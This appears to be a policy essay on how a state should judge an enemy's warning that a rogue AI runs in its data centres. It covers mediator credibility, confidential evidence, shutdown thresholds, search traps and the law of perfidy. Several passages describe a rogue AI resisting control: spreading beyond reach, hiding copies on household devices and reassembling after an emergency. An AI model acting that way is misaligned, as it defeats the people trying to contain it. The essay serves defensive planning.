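After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, tried to convince its ruling generals that Britain would fight to retake the islands. Haig sent an envoy to tell General Leopoldo Galtieri this in private. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." Haig was right, but the generals knew that he sympathized with Britain and would have said the same thing if Britain had been bluffing.

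In 1999 the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milošević, had to judge whether NATO would follow its bombing campaign with an invasion. The Russian envoy, Viktor Chernomyrdin, persuaded him to accept a deal. Kydd thinks this worked because Russia sided with Serbia, so Milošević could trust its judgment that NATO would invade.

An impartial mediator who only wants peace has the same problem as Haig. In Kydd's model, one side decides how much to demand without knowing whether the other would rather fight than concede it. The mediator has some information about this, though it may be wrong. Whatever she has learned, warning that the other side will fight leads to a smaller demand and makes war less likely. With Kydd's illustrative values, a mediator who thinks the other side would probably back down faces a 20 per cent chance of war if she says so. If she says it would probably fight and her listener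 believes her, the chance falls to about 3 per cent. She therefore has a strong reason to lie, and a listener who understands this ignores her. A mediator who shares some of the listener's aims can be believed, but one who favours large demands even more than the listener does has a reason to claim falsely that the other side will back down.

If A's claim is true, A should want B to hear it from people who would hate to see B's computers shut down. NATO likewise accepted a mediator who leaned against it, because only such a mediator could convince Serbia. Kydd adds that even a side with something to hide may accept such a mediator if refusing would expose it. For the same reason, a government with a forged claim would find it awkward to refuse experts friendly to B.

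Suitable people are rare, however. Haig knew the British well because he had worked with them for years, which is also why the Argentines did not trust him. B would distrust engineers from A's AI companies for the same reason.

A panel without ties to either side could make the finding, and a government that B trusts could then read the evidence, including the confidential part, and advise B privately. That government would have no vote on the finding, so it would not compromise the panel's independence.

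#### Experts who fear an AI catastrophe

Many people who study loss of control do so because they think it could be disastrous. They may prefer ten unnecessary shutdowns to one rogue AI left running. Like the mediator who only wants peace, they have a reason to recommend the same thing whatever they find.

Suppose 1,000 claims reach the neutral body over the years and 50 of them are true. The numbers are invented.

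| Evidence after the inquiry | Claims | True claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 700 | 7 | 1% |
| Mixed | 250 | 20 | 8% |
| Strong | 50 | 23 | 46% |

Experts who use B's threshold of 20 per cent endorse only the claims with strong evidence, so a claim they endorse has a 46 per cent probability of being true, and B shuts down. Experts who would shut down at 5 per cent also endorse the claims with mixed evidence. They endorse 43 of the 50 true claims instead of 23, but their false endorsement rate rises from about 3 to 27 per cent, so only 14 per cent of the claims they endorse are true. If B knows this, it ignores every endorsement. The experts' caution then makes B less safe, because even the 23 rogue AIs for which there was strong evidence keep running.

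But when such experts decline to endorse a claim, B has good reason to relax. In the example, only 1 per cent of the claims they turn down are true.

The body can avoid most of this by publishing its probability and leaving the decision to B. A worried expert who believes the probability is 15 per cent could still report 25, so the members should write down, before they see any evidence, the probability at which they would favour a shutdown. If most of their thresholds are far below B's, the body needs other members, perhaps people who run hospitals or railways and know what an outage does.

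#### How far the argument applies to experts

One of the two exceptions Kydd allows is that a neutral expert may be credible when both sides are uncertain about facts in the world, because neither side then has the answer to hide. For example, both sides are uncertain whether an AI can survive the loss of a certain access key, but A knows whether it forged its logs. B should therefore give more weight to the neutral body's technical findings than to its assurance that A is sincere.

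The other exception is a mediator who cares about her reputation. If she wants to be hired again, she may tell the truth even when a lie would help today. But this works only if somebody can later find out whether she lied, which is often impossible in ordinary mediation. If a small demand keeps the peace, nobody learns whether the other side would have fought over a larger one. The experts' claim is easier to check, because B's engineers can search the disks after a shutdown. The engineers may not publish what they find, so the agreement should oblige B to show the neutral body the result.

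The conclusions about bias change when the task is to convince one side that the other is trustworthy. Kydd (2006), in *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, finds that a mediator who favours one side is ineffective at this, as is one who cares only about cooperation. A credible mediator has a stake in the issue, holds moderate views on it and does not stand to lose too much from conflict. B's question about whether A is honest is closer to this case, so a friend of B who is the right person to confirm the danger may still be the wrong one to vouch for A. Kydd thinks a mediator's concern for their reputation can make up for a limited bias.

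Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues suggest in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation* that mediators from democracies are more credible because their own press is more likely to expose them if they deceive. An expert from a country with a free press might therefore be easier to believe, but journalists can hardly check a finding that rests on secret records.

### What a confidential go-between adds

The mediators in Kydd's model have information of their own. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) examines a mediator who has no information of their own, no stake in the outcome and no power to enforce anything. It shows that such a mediator can still make peace more likely than direct talks, at least when the talks consist of a single exchange of messages and either war would be destructive or the two sides know little about each other.

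The mediator does this by keeping the players' reports secret. Suppose two players are dividing 100 points, and each is strong or weak with equal probability. If they fight, only 70 points remain. A strong player takes all 70 from a weak one, and two players of equal strength get 35 each. Each player tells the mediator in confidence how strong they are. If both report weakness, she proposes an equal split. If one reports strength and the other weakness, she proposes 70 for the strong player and 30 for the weak one five times out of eight, and an equal split otherwise. If both report strength, she proposes an equal split half the time, and the other half she walks out and they fight.

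A weak player can then admit weakness without always getting a worse offer, because its strong opponent is sometimes offered the same equal split that two strong players would get. The risk that the mediator will walk out discourages weak players from claiming to be strong. If everyone reports truthfully and accepts the proposals, the result is peace 87.5 per cent of the time.

Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, tested this with 12 sessions of 12 people each, mostly students in New York. A computer mediated by following the published rules. The share of weak players' messages that admitted weakness rose from 31 per cent in direct talks to 57 per cent with the computer. In a second version of the game, where only a third of the players were strong, it rose from 30 to 64 per cent. But peace was no more frequent with the computer than in direct talks.

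This is partly because a strong player who receives the equal offer expects to do equally well by accepting or fighting, so a small amount of lying by others is enough to make fighting the better choice. The participants' mistakes lost each of them little money but caused many more conflicts. They were also playing anonymously for an average of 28 dollars, so the percentages are weak evidence of how governments at war would behave. Still, the experiment gives some reason to expect that B would be more candid with the neutral body than with A. It also suggests that candour alone may not change what either side does.

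B could tell the body in confidence that one of the three data centres schedules its trains. The body could then recommend disconnecting only the other two. If the body also leaves out data centres for ordinary reasons, such as weak evidence, A cannot tell whether the omitted one matters to B's army.

The scheme depends on a mediator who is prepared to quit. Hörner and colleagues note that mediation may do no better than direct talks if the mediator cannot commit to quitting. Experts who fear a catastrophe will find it hard to abandon an inquiry into a possible rogue AI, and a government that knows this can withhold records and wait for them to make concessions. The expert body should therefore set the conditions for ending its inquiry before the inquiry starts.

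These results do not contradict Kydd's, because Hörner and colleagues accept that some bias may help when a mediator has to convey information of her own. The neutral body collects private information from each side and also reports its own finding, so it needs to be impartial enough for each side to confide in it, and B needs a separate reason to believe the finding.

### Secrets that A will not show to B

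A's best evidence may come from a spy or a tap on one of B's cables. If A shows it to B, B will arrest the spy or stop using the cable. Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance*, call this a disclosure dilemma. A state would gain by exposing another's misconduct, but others could then adapt in ways that harm the state that exposed it. After the United States published photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, the CIA concluded that doing so had damaged its ability to collect intelligence. In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan was misleading it about a secret nuclear weapons programme, but kept them secret.

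A could publish its conclusions and leave out the sources. Carnegie and Carson argue that this seldom persuades anyone, because it omits the details a sceptic needs. They propose that international organisations act as a "bank vault". A state gives an organisation the raw material in confidence, the organisation's experts compare it with other sources, and everyone else receives only the conclusions. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, also considers such sharing critical to effective verification, though risky for both the intelligence agencies and the inspectors.

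Some evidence suggests that the vault works. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, studied intelligence sharing with the IAEA. When the agency strengthened its protection of secrets, states shared more with it and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. The protection does not have to be perfect. One official told them that member states expected a few governments known for cyber espionage to get into some of the organisation's systems. With A and B, though, the government most likely to break in is the one that must not see the material.

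A can also choose which secrets to share, as Ukraine chose which samples to submit. It would share the intercept in which B's engineers discuss a strange program, but might withhold the next one, in which they learn the program was a faulty update.

Revealing a source makes A's claim more credible only if the body can establish that the source existed and that A stands to lose it. A loses something by giving up a real source, which it doesn't by sending a letter, but it would also lose nothing by revealing a source it had invented.

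B can't rebut evidence it hasn't seen, which was Iran's complaint about the documents in its case. Suppose secret evidence raises the share of true claims that the body endorses from 60 to 80 per cent. If the false endorsement rate stays at 10 per cent, an endorsement raises p to about 30 per cent instead of 24. If secrecy lets more forgeries through and the false endorsement rate doubles to 20 per cent, p reaches only about 17 per cent and B should stay online. The neutral body should therefore report two probabilities, one with the secret evidence and one without it. If only the first is above B's threshold, B knows that its decision depends on material that A supplied and B's engineers could not examine.

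### Whether governments listen

Statistics on past crises suggest that outsiders can influence governments in conflict. According to Kydd, William Dixon examined 640 disputes between states since the Second World War and found that mediation and communication were associated with less escalation and more peaceful settlements. This may partly be because mediators are more welcome in disputes that are easier to settle. Christopher Gelpi studied mediation by state leaders in crises between 1918 and 1988 and found that challengers did worse when they were allied with the mediator, which fits the idea that governments accept restraint from their friends. But an ally can also threaten to withdraw its support, so the challengers may have responded to pressure rather than information.

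These studies concern mediators, most of whom could offer more than a technical finding. When neutral experts have reported on facts during a conflict, governments have often carried on regardless. Iraq continued its gas attacks after UN specialists named it as responsible in 1986. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq within two weeks of the IAEA rejecting the Niger documents.

In both cases the finding conflicted with what a government had already decided it wanted. B's position is somewhat different, because the finding concerns a danger to B itself. If the claim is true, B would gain by acting on it, and would want to know even if it disliked the source. But the finding would have to persuade B to weaken itself in front of an enemy, which neither Iraq nor the United States was asked to do. B's government is most likely to act if the neutral body tells B's own engineers where to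 look and they find something too.

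## Shaping a shutdown request that is safe to accept

A can also make its request easier to accept by asking for less. Better proof raises p, the probability that the claim is true, while a smaller request can lower the threshold C/(C + L) that p must reach.

Take a data centre where the averted loss L is four times the false-alarm cost C, so the threshold is 20 per cent. Now A asks B only to cut the building's links to the outside world and leave the machines and the line to the railways running. The trains still move, so say C falls to a fifth. The AI can't spread from the building any more, but it keeps running, so say L falls to a half. Measured in units of the old C, the new threshold is

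0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 2) = 9.1%

When good forgeries fool the neutral body 30 per cent of the time, its endorsement raises p to 9.5 per cent. That is much too low for a full shutdown but just enough for this one.

Asking B to shut down less doesn't always lower the threshold. If the three data centres were identical and A named only one, C and L would both fall to a third of their values and the threshold would stay at 20 per cent. A smaller request lowers the threshold only if it reduces C by a larger proportion than L.

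A partial option also raises how high p must be to justify a full shutdown. By going from the partial cut to the full one, B loses another 0.8 and averts another 2, so B should do it only if p is above 0.8 ÷ 2.8, or about 29 per cent. An endorsement that raises p to 24 per cent would have justified a full shutdown if B had no partial option, but with that option it justifies only the partial shutdown.

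A smaller request also gives A less reason to lie. If a successful ruse is worth 20 to A instead of 100, A loses 3 by trying the cheap forgery from the earlier example and 14 by trying the good one, even if B always obeys an endorsement. Neither forgery is worth trying unless a successful ruse is worth more than 50 to A.

### What a shutdown costs and whether it works

Both C and L are guesses, and the research on them mostly concerns much larger shutdowns. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examined three actions the United States might take quickly and alone against a rogue AI that had spread worldwide.

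One way to shut down a rogue AI is to explode nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and ordinary building materials might still protect many computers. The explosions would also look like a first strike to other nuclear powers.

Another option is to shut down the internet. Twelve organisations run the root servers of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. If all the root servers went down, most lookups would probably fail after a day, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Cutting the physical connections is harder, because there are more than 1,500 exchange points where networks meet. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest, along with key groups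 of undersea cables, would probably disrupt most traffic. It would also disrupt banks, emergency services and the people trying to remove the AI, and the AI would still be running on the disconnected machines.

The last option is to release other AI programs to hunt the rogue one or use up its computing power. Vermeer considers this relatively more promising but highly speculative, since a program with enough freedom to defeat the rogue AI might also escape control.

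He concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that governments need to plan and coordinate before a crisis. He thinks cutting power to a group of data centres would probably be better than a pulse if the targets are known. This supports a request like A's only weakly, because he deliberately did not assess how well local measures work.

Others agree that location matters most. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) considers shutdown relatively straightforward if the AI is confined to data centres, but warns that finding a rogue AI's hardware could be effectively impossible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that switching off one system may not stop a process that already runs through several others.

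*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) covers what to do after the first cut. Gruetzemacher peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper, so his agreement with much of it is not entirely independent. For an accidental loss of control, such as AI systems that feed each other's errors, he recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-offs that operators can quickly reset, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices plunge. For an AI that resists control, he recommends escalating steps, each of which stays in place until someone has verified that the threat is gone. Lifting them earlier "essentially resets the clock", because the AI might have hidden pieces of itself on household devices, with a small program that monitors the news and reassembles them once the emergency seems over.

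Gruetzemacher also doubts that an incident would often involve just two or three data centres. He expects it to stay within one or to spread far more widely. He says this in a footnote and gives no data, but B could reasonably ask A why its list has exactly three entries.

His most useful suggestion for B is to prepare for the outage, because leaders are more likely to order a shutdown if they know the harm will be manageable. If B can move its train scheduling to another building tonight, C falls regardless of what A does.

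### Making the claimant pay as well

The designs that follow are proposals based on reasoning about A and B, not on any agreement between real enemies.

A could make its letter more credible by first shutting down some of its own data centres, since a government that had made up the rogue AI would rather keep its computers on. A gains at most 10 from the good forgery, so if it loses more than 10 from the shutdown, the forgery is no longer profitable. The shutdown also protects other countries if the AI has reached A too. Neutral engineers can partly check it from abroad, because when a network leaves the internet, the routes to it disappear from other networks' routing tables.

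The weakness is that B doesn't know how much A loses by shutting down. A may have picked an old building, or copied everything important elsewhere the week before. The machines may also still be working over a private line that outsiders can't see. If A is honest, it may disarm itself and still fail to convince B.

Alternatively, both sides could shut down matching systems at the same time. B then loses less, because A has fewer working computers to exploit B's shutdown. The two sides could proceed in small steps, perhaps one link an hour, so that a side that cheats gains only an hour's lead on one link. But they will argue about which systems match. If A's army still plans its trains on paper, it loses little when both railway systems shut down. And if the AI is only in B, A's shutdown does nothing to contain it and cuts off services that A's own civilians use.

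### Shorter and more selective cuts

A short disconnection limits the disruption from a false alarm to a few hours. B should leave the machines powered on, because switching them off erases their working memory, where B's engineers might find the AI. If neutral victims are watching, the disconnection can also serve as the timed stop test.

A brief disconnection is a poor way to contain the AI. An AI that notices the lost connection can wait, and Gruetzemacher's warning about resetting the clock applies in full. Two hours offline may also reduce L as much as C, leaving the threshold unchanged. The disconnection is worthwhile if B uses the time to copy and search disks, then reconnects the machines with only a few functions enabled.

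B could also disconnect civilian systems before military ones. This would protect its army and give A little military reason to lie. But civilians would be harmed first, even though the AI may be running in a military building. Many data centres also serve both civilian and military customers, and A may be happy to damage B's economy.

Within the civilian group, B could start with clusters that train commercial models, because an advanced AI needs many GPUs, and leave the hospitals until last. B should again give its reasons only to the neutral body and leave some unimportant systems running so that A can't tell which ones matter.

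### A pause in attacks

A pause in the fighting would reduce the risk that A attacks during the shutdown. If the pause cut C by three quarters for the data centre that schedules the trains, the threshold there would fall from 50 to 20 per cent.

Neutral observers could watch the railway lines and the front, and report any attack to both sides. They can see artillery, but they would probably miss a cyberattack until it did damage, and a missile would hit before they could report it. A could also use the pause to move troops into position. If A is losing the war, it may even have raised a false alarm to get the pause. B can reduce these risks by limiting the pause to a few hours and to particular places, and by agreeing to it only after the body has reported.

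### Letting B search its own networks

The least demanding request is for B to search its own systems for the AI. A gives B indicators of the AI's presence, such as file fingerprints, account names or the addresses it contacts. B shuts nothing down until its own engineers have found something.

A search can greatly change p, the probability that the AI is there. Suppose the search detects the AI 70 per cent of the time when it is there, and wrongly reports it 5 per cent of the time when it isn't. If p starts at 9.5 per cent, it rises to about 60 per cent if the search reports the AI and falls to about 3 per cent if it doesn't.

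#### The indicators may be a trap

A could include the fingerprint of a program that B's railways need, hoping B's engineers will delete it. The file of indicators could itself contain malware. A hurried search may also lead administrators to log in to infected machines, where A's spies can steal their passwords.

The cleverest trap is for A to plant what the indicators describe. If A already has access to B's data centres, it can leave a few strange files there and tell B where to look. B's engineers would find them and believe they had confirmed the claim independently. If planting files raises the chance of a hit on a false claim to 30 per cent, a hit raises p only to just under 20 per cent. An engineer should therefore ask whether the files do anything, when they arrived and whether an intruder from A could have put them there. A running model that fills a rack of GPUs is much harder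 to plant than a file.

#### The reply reveals what B can see

If B answers that it found the files in two of the three data centres, A learns that B can monitor those two, and perhaps not the third. The speed of the answer shows how good B's tools are. A could also slip the fingerprints of its own spy programs into the list. If the programs soon stop sending data back, A knows that B can find them. Otherwise, A knows they are safe to use.

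B should therefore take the indicators as plain text, through the neutral body, and search offline copies of the disks first. The body can add invented indicators to the list, so that if B's engineers report finding one, it will know something is wrong with the search. B should send its results only to the body, on a date fixed beforehand, and should not clean up in a way that A can match to the list. Even then, B's next actions will reveal some information, since A will notice if B disconnects a building, for example.

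### Whether a false alarm breaks the law

B may not be able to rely on the law to deter A from lying. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, but it permits ruses, including misinformation. Price (2020), in the Harvard National Security Journal, reports that most lawyers regard the rule on perfidy as binding even on states outside the treaty.

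Perfidy is a narrow kind of lie. The NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, Estonia, sets out four conditions in CCDCOE's *Perfidy and ruses of war*:

1. The lie concerns a protection that the law of war itself grants.
2. It leads the enemy to believe that he is entitled to that protection or must grant it.
3. The liar betrays this belief on purpose.
4. Someone on the enemy's side dies or suffers injury as a result.

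The Red Cross would add capture to the last condition, while the United States would not. Damage to property or data alone is not enough.

A's false alarm appears not to meet the first condition. The law of war protects the wounded, civilians and soldiers who surrender, but the presence of a rogue AI doesn't entitle anyone to protection. A's letter would therefore be a lawful ruse, even if B's soldiers died because their trains had stopped.

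The answer changes if A adds a promise of safety. If A asked B to send engineers under a white flag to discuss the AI, and then shot them, that would be perfidy. Price explains that using the white flag only to gain time would not violate the rule against perfidy, but would still be unlawful because the law bans any improper use of the flag.

The Tallinn Manual 2.0, in which a group of international lawyers set out how existing law applies to cyber operations, records a disagreement over whether deceiving a machine can be perfidy. In its example, malware disguised as a medical update kills an official through his pacemaker. Most of the lawyers considered this perfidy. The others disagreed because "confidence presupposes human involvement", and Price agrees with them, arguing that computers have no beliefs to betray.

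The dispute would matter if B built a circuit breaker that reacted automatically to warnings from abroad, because A could then trip it without deceiving any person. But on either view the lie must concern a legal protection, so a false AI alarm would probably still be a ruse. B would be safest if no message from its enemy could trigger a shutdown automatically.

*Toward Clarifying the Gap Between Prohibited Perfidy and Ruses* argues that current law fails to prevent malicious use of its protections. A's letter invokes none of those protections, so closing that gap might not cover it. Distress signals may offer a better model. The law already forbids misusing internationally recognised ones, and states could agree on a registered signal for a rogue AI and ban its misuse in the same way.

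### If A borrows a neutral name

Misusing a protected emblem is unlawful even if nobody is hurt. CCDCOE's *Scenario 15* describes a similar case, in which a state hacks a Red Cross phone app and announces that aid will be handed out beside a bridge. The crowd blocks the bridge, and enemy reinforcements can't cross. According to the analysis, the message probably violated the rules on protected names and emblems, but it wasn't perfidy because it deceived civilians and not the enemy's forces.

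The table applies these rules to A and B. Its answers are interpretations of the sources above, and no court has tested them in a case involving a false AI alarm.

| What A does | Is it perfidy? | Is it unlawful anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a false alarm in its own name | No | Probably not |
| Forges an endorsement with the UN emblem | Not by itself | Yes on paper, less settled on a screen |
| Forges a formal Red Cross document | Not by itself | Probably |
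| Writes from a false icrc.org address, without the emblem | Not by itself | The Tallinn experts disagreed |
| Uses a neutral state's flag or insignia | Not by itself | Yes on paper, less settled on a screen |
| Forges a report by a private expert panel with no protected emblem | Not by itself | Probably not |
| Sends soldiers disguised as the panel's civilian experts to kill | Yes | Yes |

The risk of a forged endorsement is a good reason to set up the neutral body under the UN or a neutral government. Forgery would then more clearly break the law, which might deter it. Someone could still send a forgery, so the body should sign its reports cryptographically and give both sides the verification key in advance.

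### A decision sequence for State B

B's officials would have to make these choices within hours, so they should rehearse them. In an exercise that RAND ran four times, a mock US National Security Council responded to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). B could use the following sequence in its own rehearsal.

1. **Check the message.** B confirms the sender through a second channel and acknowledges receipt, but says nothing about the named data centres.
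2. **Check for immediate danger.** If B's own engineers can see an AI doing serious harm that they cannot stop, B cuts the affected systems at once and skips to step 9.
3. **Save the evidence and reduce C.** B stops the deletion of logs, copies disks and memory, and quietly moves military and hospital work to other buildings.
4. **Question the claimant.** Through the neutral body, B asks A for indicators, for the original records and for the reason A has not cut its own links.
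5. **Set the thresholds.** For each data centre, the people who run its services estimate C and L for a partial and a full cut. They write the figures down before they see the body's finding.
6. **Search.** B's engineers look for the indicators on offline copies, and then for anything else that should not be there. They consider whether A could have planted what they find.
7. **Combine the evidence.** B takes the body's probability for each data centre, with and without A's secret evidence, and adjusts it for the search. It does not count the same records twice.
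8. **Choose.** In the example at the start of this section, B stays online and keeps searching if p is below 9 per cent. Between 9 and 29 per cent it makes the partial cut, and above 29 per cent the full one. If p falls just short, B asks A for a matching shutdown or a pause in attacks, and calculates again.
9. **Cut without warning.** B picks the moment itself, doesn't announce it, and puts its air defences and network staff on alert beforehand.
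10. **See whether it worked.** If the activity continues at victims abroad, the AI is probably running elsewhere too, or was never in the building. B lowers its estimate of L and reconsiders the cut.
11. **Reconnect in stages.** B keeps the cut in place until its engineers have removed what they found, or have searched thoroughly and found nothing. It brings the machines back with limited functions and watches them.
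12. **Show the result.** B lets the neutral body examine copies of the relevant disks, with military secrets removed under the agreed rules, so that the body can publish whether A's claim was true.
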